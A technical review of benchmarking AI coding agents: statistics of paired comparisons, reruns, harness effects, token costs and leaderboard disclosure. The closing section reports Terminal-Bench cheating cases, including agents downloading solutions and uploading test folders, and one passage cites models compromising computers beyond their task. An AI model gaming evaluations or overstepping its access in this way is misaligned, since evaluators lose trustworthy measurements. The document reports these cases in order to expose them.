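| Choice of tasks | 2.8 |
| Both together | 3.5 |

An evaluator who reran this benchmark and reported only the spread of the scores would give an error of 2.0 points instead of 3.5. The 2.0 figure is correct for predicting the next run on the same 128 tasks, but a claim about how well the agent handles this kind of work needs the 3.5 figure. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) criticizes the Terminal-Bench paper for basing its confidence intervals only on variation between runs.

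### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

When two systems attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard selection lowers both scores. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking at the results task by task. Tasks that both systems solve, or both fail, don't affect the difference between the scores. If only system A solves b tasks and only system B solves c, then

difference = (b − c)/n.

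McNemar's test checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. If the two systems are equally good, each task on which they disagree is equally likely to go to A or B, like a coin toss. The test gives the probability that this many tosses would split at least as unevenly as b and c.

Suppose two systems attempt 445 tasks and disagree on 13% of them, or 58 tasks. The significance of the result depends on how those 58 divide:

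| Solved only by A | Solved only by B | Difference (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 25 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| 36 | 22 | 3.1 | 0.09 |
| 37 | 21 | 3.6 | 0.048 |
| 40 | 18 | 4.9 | 0.005 |

A lead of 16 tasks is therefore just enough to be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

To find out in advance how large a difference this comparison can detect, an evaluator needs the standard error of the difference. When the difference is small and f is the share of tasks on which the systems disagree, it is approximately

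SE = √(f/n) = √(0.13/445) = 1.7 points.

A measured difference has to exceed about 1.96 standard errors, or 3.4 points, to be significant. If the true difference were exactly 3.4 points, the measured one would fall short about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

(1.96 + 0.84) × 1.7 = 4.8 points.

Liu and Han calculated 5.2 points for a similar case, using the exact version of McNemar's test and a disagreement rate of 14%.

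Pairing makes a considerable difference. If both systems solve about 80% of the tasks, comparing only their pass rates gives a standard error of 2.7 points, so the true difference would have to be 7.5 points for the same chance of detection.

### Why 45 tasks are too few

With the same 13% rate of disagreement, two systems would have different outcomes on only about six of 45 tasks. If one system solved all six, the p-value would be 0.03, which is significant. If one solved five and the other solved one, the p-value would be 0.22. The difference would therefore be significant only if one system solved all six, a lead of 13 points.

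Liu and Han calculated that, with 45 tasks and a disagreement rate of 14%, a true difference of 12.9 points would be detected only half the time, and no difference would have an 80% chance of detection. These limits apply only at that disagreement rate. A 30-point lead would require the systems to disagree on at least 30% of the tasks and would be much easier to detect. But 45 tasks are too few to settle a difference of three or four points.

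### What repeated runs can fix

Running each system K times and averaging the results for each task divides the variance between runs by K, but doesn't change the variance due to the choice of tasks. In Miller's example, the probability of solving a task is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two runs reduce the total variance of the score by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

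The benefit of a paired comparison depends on why the systems disagree. The table continues the example with 445 tasks and shows the smallest true difference, in points, that has an 80% chance of being detected. In the middle column, all the disagreement comes from variation between runs. In the last column, half the variance comes from tasks that consistently favor one system.

| Runs of each system | All run variation | Half run variation |
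|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Wang found that variation between runs usually accounts for most of the noise in paired comparisons of language models, especially closely related ones. One example compared two versions of a model that had started training from the same point. Averaging each version's SWE-bench Verified results over five consecutive training checkpoints raised the difference between the versions from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

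Extra runs are a poor substitute for extra tasks, though. Ten runs on 45 tasks require 450 attempts, about as many as one run on 445 tasks. At best they can detect the same 4.8-point difference, and they can detect only larger differences if some tasks consistently favor one system.

Evaluators also shouldn't count repeated attempts as new tasks. *Change2Task* (2026) compared 200 original coding tasks with regenerated versions, running four agents three times on each version. Of the 2,400 pairs of attempts, 133 succeeded only on the original and 135 only on the new version, which gives a p-value of 0.95. The two versions were clearly similar in difficulty on average. But the reported margin of about 1.3 points was calculated as if all 2,400 pairs were independent, so it is too narrow if some tasks are consistently easier in one version.

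### How many runs to do

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend choosing the number of runs before the experiment. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ the difference to detect, each system needs at least

2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)² runs

for an 80% chance of detection at the 0.05 level. With their median σ of 1.5 points, a 5-point difference needs two runs of each system, a 2-point difference nine and a 1-point difference 36. These numbers cover only variation between runs. They tell an evaluator which system is better on these 500 tasks, but not whether the lead would hold on another 500.

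Liu and Han's results show how a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, three agent harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, and the difference was statistically significant. Averaged over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

A team that cares about one task may need far more runs, because it can't average over hundreds of tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. Comparisons based on three runs picked the weaker combination 28% to 44% of the time. Reliable comparisons would have needed roughly 39 to 113 runs each. But three attempts were enough to get a better program, since the team could keep the one that scored best on a separate evaluation set.

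Repeated runs also show how consistent a system is. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting two measures alongside the average pass rate. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a task, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. If an agent solves a task in c of m runs, with C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, then

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k),
pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k).

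The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. A task that an agent solves in five of ten runs counts as 50% in the ordinary pass rate, 99.6% in pass@5 and 0.4% in pass^5.

DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had an average pass rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Pass@5 is useful when someone can check five patches and choose the one that works. For an agent that gets one attempt and works without supervision, the average pass rate and pass^5 are more relevant.

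## The same model in different agent harnesses

A model usually scores differently in different agent harnesses, but its score also varies between runs in the same harness. Studies that kept the model fixed and changed the harness disagree about how much the change matters. Two report gaps of more than 20 points between the best and worst harness. Liu and Han, who also reran their systems unchanged, found that switching harnesses altered about as many task results as a rerun did, except for a few combinations of model and harness.

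### Gaps of more than 20 points

*Claw-SWE-Bench* compared OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant, with four similar agent harnesses on 350 GitHub issues in eight programming languages. All five had the same prompt, container, one-hour time limit and grading. Each harness ran once with each of two models.

| Agent harness | GLM 5.1 (%) | Qwen 3.6-flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 73.4 | 66.0 |
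| Hermes Agent | 71.1 | 62.6 |
| ZeroClaw | 70.3 | 58.3 |
| GenericAgent | 63.1 | 38.6 |
| NanoBot | 60.9 | 47.4 |

The gap between the best and worst harness is 12.5 points with GLM 5.1 and 27.4 points with Qwen 3.6-flash. For comparison, nine models in OpenClaw ranged from 48.6% to 78.0%, a gap of 29.4 points.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) tested six harnesses with eight models on 106 tasks. Only 22 of the tasks involve software engineering; the rest include data analysis, office documents and server operations. Average scores ranged from 52.4 for OpenClaw to 76.2 for NanoBot.

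This score isn't a pass rate. It multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1:

score = security × completion × process.

Security is 0 if the agent broke an explicit rule and 1 otherwise. Completion measures the quality of the result. Process averages three marks from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for handling errors, choosing tools and acting consistently. The process marks account for little of the gap between NanoBot and OpenClaw, which averaged 81.6 and 60.0 on completion alone.

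The two studies rank these harnesses in opposite orders. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, OpenClaw came first with both models and NanoBot was in the bottom two. In *Harness-Bench*, NanoBot came first and OpenClaw came last. Both studies tested GLM 5.1, so the choice of models probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Neither study's gap shows that one harness is better in general.

Published scores for the same model also differ widely between harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in the standard SEAL harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. GPT-5 ranges from 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent to 49.6% in Codex on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). Different teams may have produced these scores under different conditions, so the harness may not be the only thing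 that changed.

### Comparing a harness swap with a rerun

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, using each harness as its developers ship it. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which annotators had expected to take a programmer more than an hour. Four models also attempted 447 of the remaining tasks. Agents had no web access and could call the model up to 300 times per task.

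The next table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each system solved. Where a cell has several numbers, each is from a separate run of the same system.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
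| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 (of 44) | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |

Each of the three harnesses had the highest score on two of the seven models, and two harnesses tied for the highest score on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, but all three harnesses solved 24 tasks in the second. Averaged over the seven models, the harnesses were at most 1.5 points apart, and none of the differences was significant.

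Liu and Han counted how many tasks changed from solved to unsolved, or the reverse, between two runs. A median of 13% of tasks changed after a rerun, 13% after a harness swap and 26% after a model swap. On the larger task set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had different results on 6% to 8% of tasks after a rerun and 7% to 8% after a harness swap.

Equal shares don't prove that two harnesses are equally good. Suppose a task has a chance q₁ of success in one harness and q₂ in the other. Compared with the average rerun of the two harnesses, a swap changes an extra share of results equal to

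average of (q₁ − q₂)² over all tasks.

If one harness raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points on every task, swapping harnesses changes only an extra 0.25% of results compared with a rerun. If it instead makes 5% of the tasks go from never solved to always solved, the swap changes an extra 5%. The measure is therefore good at finding tasks that depend strongly on the harness, but it can miss a small advantage spread over many tasks.

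Comparing pass rates directly on the larger set can reveal such an advantage. The table shows the first harness's lead over the second in points, with a 90% confidence interval in brackets. The comparison covers the 391 tasks that all three harnesses completed for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 445 tasks for the other models.

| Model | Claude Code over mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code over OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent over OpenCode |
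|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.1) | 2.9 (−0.3 to 6.1) | 4.7 (1.6 to 7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to 1.0) | 7.9 (4.8 to 10.9) | 9.2 (6.1 to 12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.6 (0.0 to 3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to 1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.9) | 1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to 1.2) |

In eight of the twelve comparisons, the interval rules out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. The other four all involve OpenCode with a Qwen model. A 5-point bound still allows a lead of two or three points, which could decide a place on a leaderboard. The most precise estimate is the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent over the four models, which is 0.2 points (interval −0.9 to 1.2). Claude Code sends the model far more instructions and tool descriptions than mini-SWE-agent does, so this is strong evidence that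 the extra material made little difference to the average score.

Claude Code reaches other companies' models through a compatibility layer, which might lower its scores with them. Claude Opus 5.5 needs no such layer in any of the three harnesses. With that model, Claude Code led by about 2 points on the larger set, a difference that wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and had no lead on the hard tasks.

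Runs on the same task also edited similar sets of source files. Liu and Han scored the similarity between two runs' sets, with 1 meaning identical. The score averaged 0.80 for reruns, 0.79 for harness swaps and 0.74 for model swaps. The differences are small because most of these fixes involve a single file.

They found that no harness was consistently best outside software repair either. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the intervals ruled out differences between harnesses of more than 2 points on 400 spreadsheet tasks. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

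### OpenCode with two different models

Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger task set. The likely cause is the cap of 32,000 tokens on a single reply. When Qwen's reasoning reached the cap, OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue, and the run ended. Of the 34 runs that ended this way, 32 left the repository unchanged. In Claude Code, replies reached a cap in 52 runs, but the harness prompted the model to continue, and only one of those runs ended at the cap.

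Liu and Han tested this explanation in three ways:

- They gave OpenCode the same time limit as Claude Code on the hard tasks. It solved 32 of 89 attempts, compared with 31 of 89 before, so a shorter time limit wasn't the reason.
- They raised the cap to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks. OpenCode solved 99 of 146 attempts, up from 86 with the old cap (p = 0.076).
- They added Claude Code's prompt to continue and reran 41 tasks that had failed at the cap. The pass rate was 63.4% with the prompt and 58.5% without it (p = 0.29).

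The last test was weak because reaching the cap is partly due to chance. Most of the 41 tasks didn't reach it again, and even the unmodified OpenCode succeeded in more than half of its attempts. Leaving out every task on which either harness hit a limit or lost its run cuts the two gaps from 7.9 to 3.4 points and from 9.2 to 4.6 points. The cap probably explains a large part of the deficit, but the experiments don't show exactly how much.

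With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. OpenCode's average lead was 14 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. This is the largest of 21 differences on the hard tasks, and the largest of many noisy results tends to overstate the true effect. The lead was only 1.8 points on the larger set, and about 3 points across the 490 tasks in both sets combined.

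Reasoning also mattered more in mini-SWE-agent than in the other harnesses. When Liu and Han switched it off in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model lost 11 points on the hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent. It gained 2 points in Claude Code and 3 in OpenCode, both well within the noise.

### Other studies with small gaps

The harness comparison by Dan and colleagues on SWE-Bench Pro V2 gave these pass rates in percent:

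| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 |

They also calculated how much of the variation between solved and unsolved attempts came from each source:

| Source | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Task | 31.7 |
| Model | 2.65 |
| Agent harness | 0.29 |
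| Particular pairing of model and harness | 0.36 |
| Remaining variation by task and run | 65.0 |

The harness's share is only 0.29%, even though average pass rates were 92.2% in Pi, 94.3% in mini-SWE-agent and 95.2% in OpenCode. The share is small because the result of a single attempt depends mostly on the task and on chance. The model's share is also small, although Inkling averages about 8 points below the other two models. These shares would differ with other models or harnesses.

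Inkling's 7.5-point gap between OpenCode and Pi is larger than the typical difference between reruns. Inkling solved 66 tasks only in OpenCode and 18 only in Pi, a difference with a p-value below 0.001. Neither the 30-second command timeout nor the lack of separate file tools can explain the gap, because both apply only to mini-SWE-agent. The grader crashes caused by conflicting Node versions didn't affect Inkling in Pi. Dan and colleagues don't identify the cause of the gap.

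In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a separate collection of command-line tasks from Alibaba. They ran each model once in OpenCode, Goose and a version of OpenHands. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 48% in Goose and 50% in the other two. MiniMax M2.5 scored 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. The 8-point gap has a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 18 points, so the results are consistent with either a large harness effect or almost none.

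Different limits may have contributed to that gap. Goose had to stop after 40 turns, while OpenCode had only the 15-minute time limit. Eight of Goose's 50 runs with MiniMax failed at the turn limit, and the gap between the two agents was four tasks.

Sun and colleagues (2026) also found a modest gap between harnesses in *Agents' Last Exam*. Scores differed by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and by 16.8 points across 12 models with the harness fixed. Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 7.2 points across three harnesses. Liu and Han point out that most of these results come from single runs, so it isn't clear how much of the smaller gaps would remain after a rerun. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) adds that a lean harness in the same analysis kept its accuracy at lower cost.

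### Possible reasons for the large gaps

A harness can score badly because the evaluators connected it poorly to the benchmark. OpenClaw wasn't designed to produce a patch for SWE-bench, so it needs an adapter, which is code that gives it the task and collects its answer. *Claw-SWE-Bench* tested two adapters with GLM 5.1. With the minimal one, the model had to write the patch as text in its final reply, and OpenClaw solved 19.1% of the tasks. The grader couldn't apply 69.1% of the patches. With the full adapter, the model had to edit the files, and the adapter generated the patch from the changed repository. This raised the share of tasks solved to 73.4%, and fewer than 1.5% of patches failed to apply.

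The full adapter also prepared the workspace and used a different prompt, so the 54-point difference doesn't come from the patch format alone. The difference shows that a bad adapter can make a working harness look almost useless. It can't directly explain the 27.4-point gap, because all five harnesses in that comparison had full adapters, but some of that gap could still come from how well each adapter suits its harness.

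A similar problem may have affected *Harness-Bench*, where tasks often require files in an exact format. Yao and colleagues found format violations, such as malformed data files or missing rows, in 36.4% of failed runs. In 11.1%, the agent reasoned plausibly but never produced the required output. A harness that reminds the model to write and check its output files could raise scores substantially on these tasks, but less on SWE-bench, where the evaluation harness collects the patch itself.

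Chance explains much less of the largest gaps. If five harnesses were equally good and each ran once, the best and worst would differ by about 2.3 standard deviations on average. Bjarnason and colleagues typically found a standard deviation of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, which would make the expected difference about 3.5 points. *Claw-SWE-Bench* has fewer tasks, which would raise the expected difference to about 4 points, still far below the gaps of 12.5 and 27.4 points. The *Harness-Bench* averages cover 848 attempts per harness, so chance affects them even less. The 4.9-point gap in *Agents' Last Exam*, however, could be mostly noise if its scores vary by a similar amount.

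Tight time limits can also create a gap between harnesses. On Terminal-Bench, longer limits closed a 20-point gap between Codex and Terminus-2. Liu and Han showed a similar effect with token limits. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored between 82.7% and 82.9% in all three harnesses in its first run on the larger task set. When they rescored that run, counting every attempt that had written more than about 7,900 tokens as a failure, Claude Code dropped to 53.5%, OpenCode to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent to 33.7%, a gap of about 20 points between the highest and lowest.

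The time limit can't account for the 27.4 points in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, though. GenericAgent spent an average of 321 seconds per task with Qwen 3.6-flash, so at most 9% of its runs can have used the full hour. It also wrote less than half as much text as OpenClaw. This suggests that it often stopped too early, but the paper doesn't examine why.

Weaker models may depend more on their harness. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores generally varied less between harnesses. The results from *Claw-SWE-Bench* and SWE-Bench Pro V2 fit this pattern, with the largest gaps between harnesses for Qwen 3.6-flash and Inkling. Part of the pattern is unavoidable on an easy benchmark, because a model that scores above 95% in every harness can't have a gap larger than 5 points.

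*PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long multilingual office work rather than coding, found the opposite. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1 stayed within one point across four harnesses. Training could explain this better than model strength if Claude was trained with Claude Code's tools and instructions. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on recordings from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the untrained versions varied much less. Training could also explain why some models in the component studies kept calling tools that the researchers had removed.

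The type of task probably matters as well. *OfficePrism* (2026) ran ten models in five harnesses on business tasks under two set-ups. The gap between the best and worst harness ranged from 3.5 to 15.4 points, with a median of 8.6. Most of these gaps exceed those Liu and Han found on the larger SWE-bench set. SWE-bench tasks give every harness a similar job, because the agent edits a repository and the evaluation harness collects the patch. Office tasks leave more for the agent harness to handle, such as document formats and database access.

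No single explanation covers all the large gaps. For ordinary repository repair with well-connected harnesses, the best evidence suggests that scores differ by a few points at most for most pairings of model and harness. A new pairing still needs its own test, since OpenCode was the worst choice for one model and the best for another. A small advertised gain also needs more than one run to support it. For example, Zhipu AI advertises that its own harness beats Claude Code by 2.4 points when both run Zhipu's model, but a single run on 445 tasks usually can't detect a difference that small.

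### Why a light harness can use more tokens

Harnesses that solve similar numbers of tasks can differ widely in cost. In Liu and Han's study, Claude Code with GLM-5.3-Flash cost 3.2 times as much as OpenCode in the first run and 4.0 times as much in the second. Over the two runs, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, so each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. The difference was much smaller with Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, where the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per task than the cheapest.

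Most of the tokens are input, because the harness sends the whole conversation again at every step. Let P be the preamble, which consists of the system prompt and tool descriptions, and let g be the number of tokens that each step adds to the conversation. The first call sends P tokens, the second P + g, the third P + 2g, and so on. Over T steps,

input tokens = TP + gT(T − 1)/2.

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the second grows with the square of that number, so doubling the length of a run makes the history term about four times as large. The terms are equal when T = 1 + 2P/g.

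The preamble is about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Code took an average of 104 steps on the hard tasks and mini-SWE-agent took 141. If each step adds 500 tokens, the totals are:

| Agent harness | Preamble tokens | History tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.73 million | 2.68 million | 4.40 million |
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.11 million | 4.94 million | 5.05 million |

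mini-SWE-agent saves 1.6 million tokens on the preamble, but its 37 extra steps add almost 2.3 million tokens of history. With this growth rate, the history outweighs even Claude Code's preamble after about 67 steps. The measured growth was higher, at 1,308 tokens per step in Claude Code and 1,037 in mini-SWE-agent. Using those numbers raises the totals to 8.7 and 10.3 million, with mini-SWE-agent still using more.

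GLM-5.3-Flash took about as many steps in Claude Code as in mini-SWE-agent, so Claude Code, the heavier harness, used more input. The next table compares the input calculated from the formula with the measured input for that model.

| Agent harness | Steps | Growth per step | Formula (millions) | Measured (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 88 | 937 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 80 | 648 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
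| OpenCode | 55 | 681 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The formula gives the right order but underestimates every total. One reason is that it uses the average number of steps, while long runs use disproportionately more tokens. A run of 40 steps and one of 120 together need about 25% more tokens for their history than two runs of 80. The formula also ignores compaction, which has the opposite effect because it shortens the history.

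More tokens don't always cost much more, because nearly all the input in these runs qualified for the discount on recently processed text. DeepSeek charged 3.3% of the full price for such tokens, while the provider of GLM-5.3-Flash charged 28.7%. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent therefore cost only 4% more per task than Claude Code, despite its longer history.

Dan and colleagues found in SWE-Bench Pro V2 that the token savings also depend on the model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three harnesses.

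Vats and Golev report a much larger difference. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used 1.15 million tokens per solved task, about 40 times as many as Goose, which used 28,000. But Goose's figure seems too low. Goose solved 24 of its 50 tasks, so it used about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of its 18 turns. That is less than mini-SWE-agent's preamble alone, even though Goose adds a list of the project's files to the prompt. Even with an 800-token preamble and growth of 500 tokens per step, 18 steps would need about 91,000 input tokens.

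Goose's count therefore probably omits most of the text it resends at each turn. Vats and Golev say that differences in token accounting may contribute to the gap, but still consider the 40-fold ratio robust. The comparison between OpenCode and OpenHands is more reliable because both report their tokens in the same format. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands with Qwen, and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax.

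## Leaderboard rules, benchmark versions and disclosure

Because the agent harness can change a score, leaderboard operators have to decide which harness each model gets. Some evaluators run every model in the same minimal harness, while others run each model in its developer's own product. Using the same minimal harness for every model doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking. On SWE-Bench Pro, one organization measured Claude Opus 4.6 about 6 points ahead of GPT-5.4 and another measured it 7 points behind, although each ran both models in the same minimal harness.

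### One harness for every model

The SWE-bench website's default view of SWE-bench Verified is the Bash Only ranking, in which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent. The full leaderboard also accepts more elaborate systems, including some that make several attempts and review them. The SWE-bench maintainers regard these approaches as valid ways to fix an issue.

Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, used mini-SWE-agent for nearly all of its SWE-bench leaderboard until it stopped adding models in September 2026. It kept each provider's default settings except the maximum number of tokens, which it set as high as possible. Vals AI acknowledges that another harness may work better for a particular model, but prefers to treat all models alike. DeepSWE, a benchmark with newly written tasks, follows the same policy. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE runs every configuration four times in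 mini-SWE-agent, without internet access.

The main argument for a common harness is that it makes differences between models easier to interpret. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes two benchmarks for general-purpose agents because their scores depend on a complete agent product, so nobody can tell how much of a result comes from the model. Its own benchmark gives all 14 models the same harness, with no model-specific prompts or retry rules.

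Products also change between releases, so two scores from "Claude Code" may come from harnesses with different rules. For example, version 2.1.285 added a limit on background commands. Evaluators can reduce this problem by using one fixed version and publishing its number, but customers may no longer be using that version.

### Each model in its developer's product

Dan and colleagues ran six of the 11 systems in their main comparison in Claude Code or Codex and the other five in mini-SWE-agent. Models from the same developer didn't always run in the same harness. Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 ran in Claude Code, while Claude Haiku 5.5 ran in mini-SWE-agent and came last. It scored 6 points below Sonnet 5, a gap that could reflect both the model and the harness.

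*SWEeper-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can discover bugs in interactive software, uses Codex to run models that have no product of their own. A model from one company may then run in a harness that another company designed for its own models.

The argument for using products is that customers use them too, and a minimal harness may understate the performance customers get. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports higher scores in Codex than in Terminus-2. The difference is 4.2 points for GPT-5.4, 12.4 for GPT-5.4 mini and 14.7 for GPT-5.4 nano.

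The harness may also affect how safely an agent behaves. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary OpenAI experiments on how readily a model compromises computers outside its assigned task. The model's measured tendency to do so could be more than 100 times lower with a production harness and system prompt than in the company's research set-up.

But products don't always score higher. The next table includes four cases in which the same leaderboard tested a model both ways. The Terminal-Bench scores come from the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, and the others from Vals AI.

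| Model and benchmark | Minimal harness (%) | Developer's product (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 78.2 | 83.4 |
| Claude Fable 5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.5, SWE-bench Verified | 82.6 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Verified | 88.6 | 85.8 |

The products finished much sooner than mini-SWE-agent in the Vals AI runs. GPT-5.5 took 109 seconds per task in Codex and about seven minutes in mini-SWE-agent. Opus 4.8 took a little over two minutes in Claude Code and nine and a half minutes in mini-SWE-agent. A lower reasoning-effort setting in the products could explain both the speed and the lower scores, but Vals AI doesn't list the effort for these entries.

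A benchmark can report results from both a shared harness and models' native harnesses. *SWE-Serve* (2026), which tests work on software that runs AI models, evaluates every model in mini-SWE-agent and retests two leading models in their native harnesses. This takes far fewer runs than testing every model twice, but it can't show how the other models' scores depend on their harnesses.

### Harness changes within one table

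A leaderboard may change its harness over time. On Scale AI's leaderboard for the benchmark by Deng and colleagues, the top five entries ran in mini-SWE-agent and the rest in the older SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.6 is 6 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, but the two models ran in different harnesses. Some entries also had a cost cap and a limit of 50 turns, while others had a limit of 250 turns and no cost cap.

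GPT-5's reported scores vary widely under one benchmark name. Scale AI's page gives 23.3% in its description of the first results and 41.8% in the current ranking. An intermediate table by Deng and colleagues gave 36.3% for runs with 250 turns and no cost cap.

Other leaderboards also combine harnesses, but label them differently:

| Leaderboard | Harnesses in the table | Information for readers |
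|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Bash Only | mini-SWE-agent 1.x and 2.x | Version number |
| Vals AI, SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent for 84 entries, products for four | Harness name |
| Scale AI, SWE-Bench Pro | SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent | Asterisk for mini-SWE-agent, gray text for the tighter limits |
| Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified | Its own harness, Claude Code and Codex | Version number and dated list of changes |
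| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus 2 and products | Harness name |

The SWE-bench maintainers warn readers about comparing the two versions of mini-SWE-agent and say that they don't tune it to raise scores. Epoch AI went further when it replaced the harness, containers and token limits for its SWE-bench evaluation in February 2026. Scores improved significantly, so it called the new set-up version 2.0.0, retested key models and removed older results from the default graph. This prevents most accidental comparisons between old and new scores, but it requires running models again.

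Epoch AI treats Terminal-Bench differently because it takes those results from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Its chart includes every submitted combination of model and harness, but Epoch AI's own leaderboard and model pages list only the best harness for each model. This favors models with many submissions. If a model ran once in each of five equally good harnesses, and scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best score would average 1.7 points above the model's true pass rate, a boost that a model with only one submission wouldn't get.

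Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) lists results from two harnesses rather than choosing one. For *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a random sample of 50 tasks, it publishes the cost, the number of runs and downloadable logs, and marks results that the HAL team reproduced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 68% with SWE-agent and 34% with HAL's generalist agent.

HAL reports the number of runs for each entry, so readers can see how uncertain its ranking is. Only two of the 33 entries have more than one run. In one of those, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% in one run and 68% in the other, for an average of 61%. Many neighboring entries differ by much less than those 14 points.

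### Terminal-Bench's submission rules

Terminal-Bench accepts results from outside teams, so its rules also have to cover changes that submitters make to the benchmark. The standard command for version 2.1 runs every task five times. Submitters must provide logs for all passing trials and may not change the task time limits. OpenBlock Labs changed these limits in 2025.

The rules for Terminal-Bench 2.0 distinguish reward hacking by the model from cheating by the submitter. A trial in which the agent finds the solution online scores zero, but the rest of the submission can stay. If a submitter alters the benchmark to gain an advantage or gives the agent information about particular tasks, the maintainers remove the whole submission. They decide case by case whether the organization may submit again.

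Automated checks look for altered settings before publication, and other users help to find cheating afterward. The maintainers describe several cases:

- OpenBlock Labs stored encrypted solutions in the program of its agent, OB-1. The maintainers removed OB-1, and the company publicly apologized.
- QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded each task's test folder during setup. QuantFlow said this was an accident caused by code from its automated testing. The maintainers removed the results and invited the company to resubmit.
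- ForgeCode's agent started each task by writing itself a file of instructions. In several trials, it downloaded the solution and put it in that file. The maintainers changed the scores of those trials to zero.

The encrypted solutions show that logs aren't enough, because a log records the agent's commands but may not reveal where the agent's program got its information. The ForgeCode case is closer to ordinary reward hacking, although the harness's first step led to the retrieved answer.

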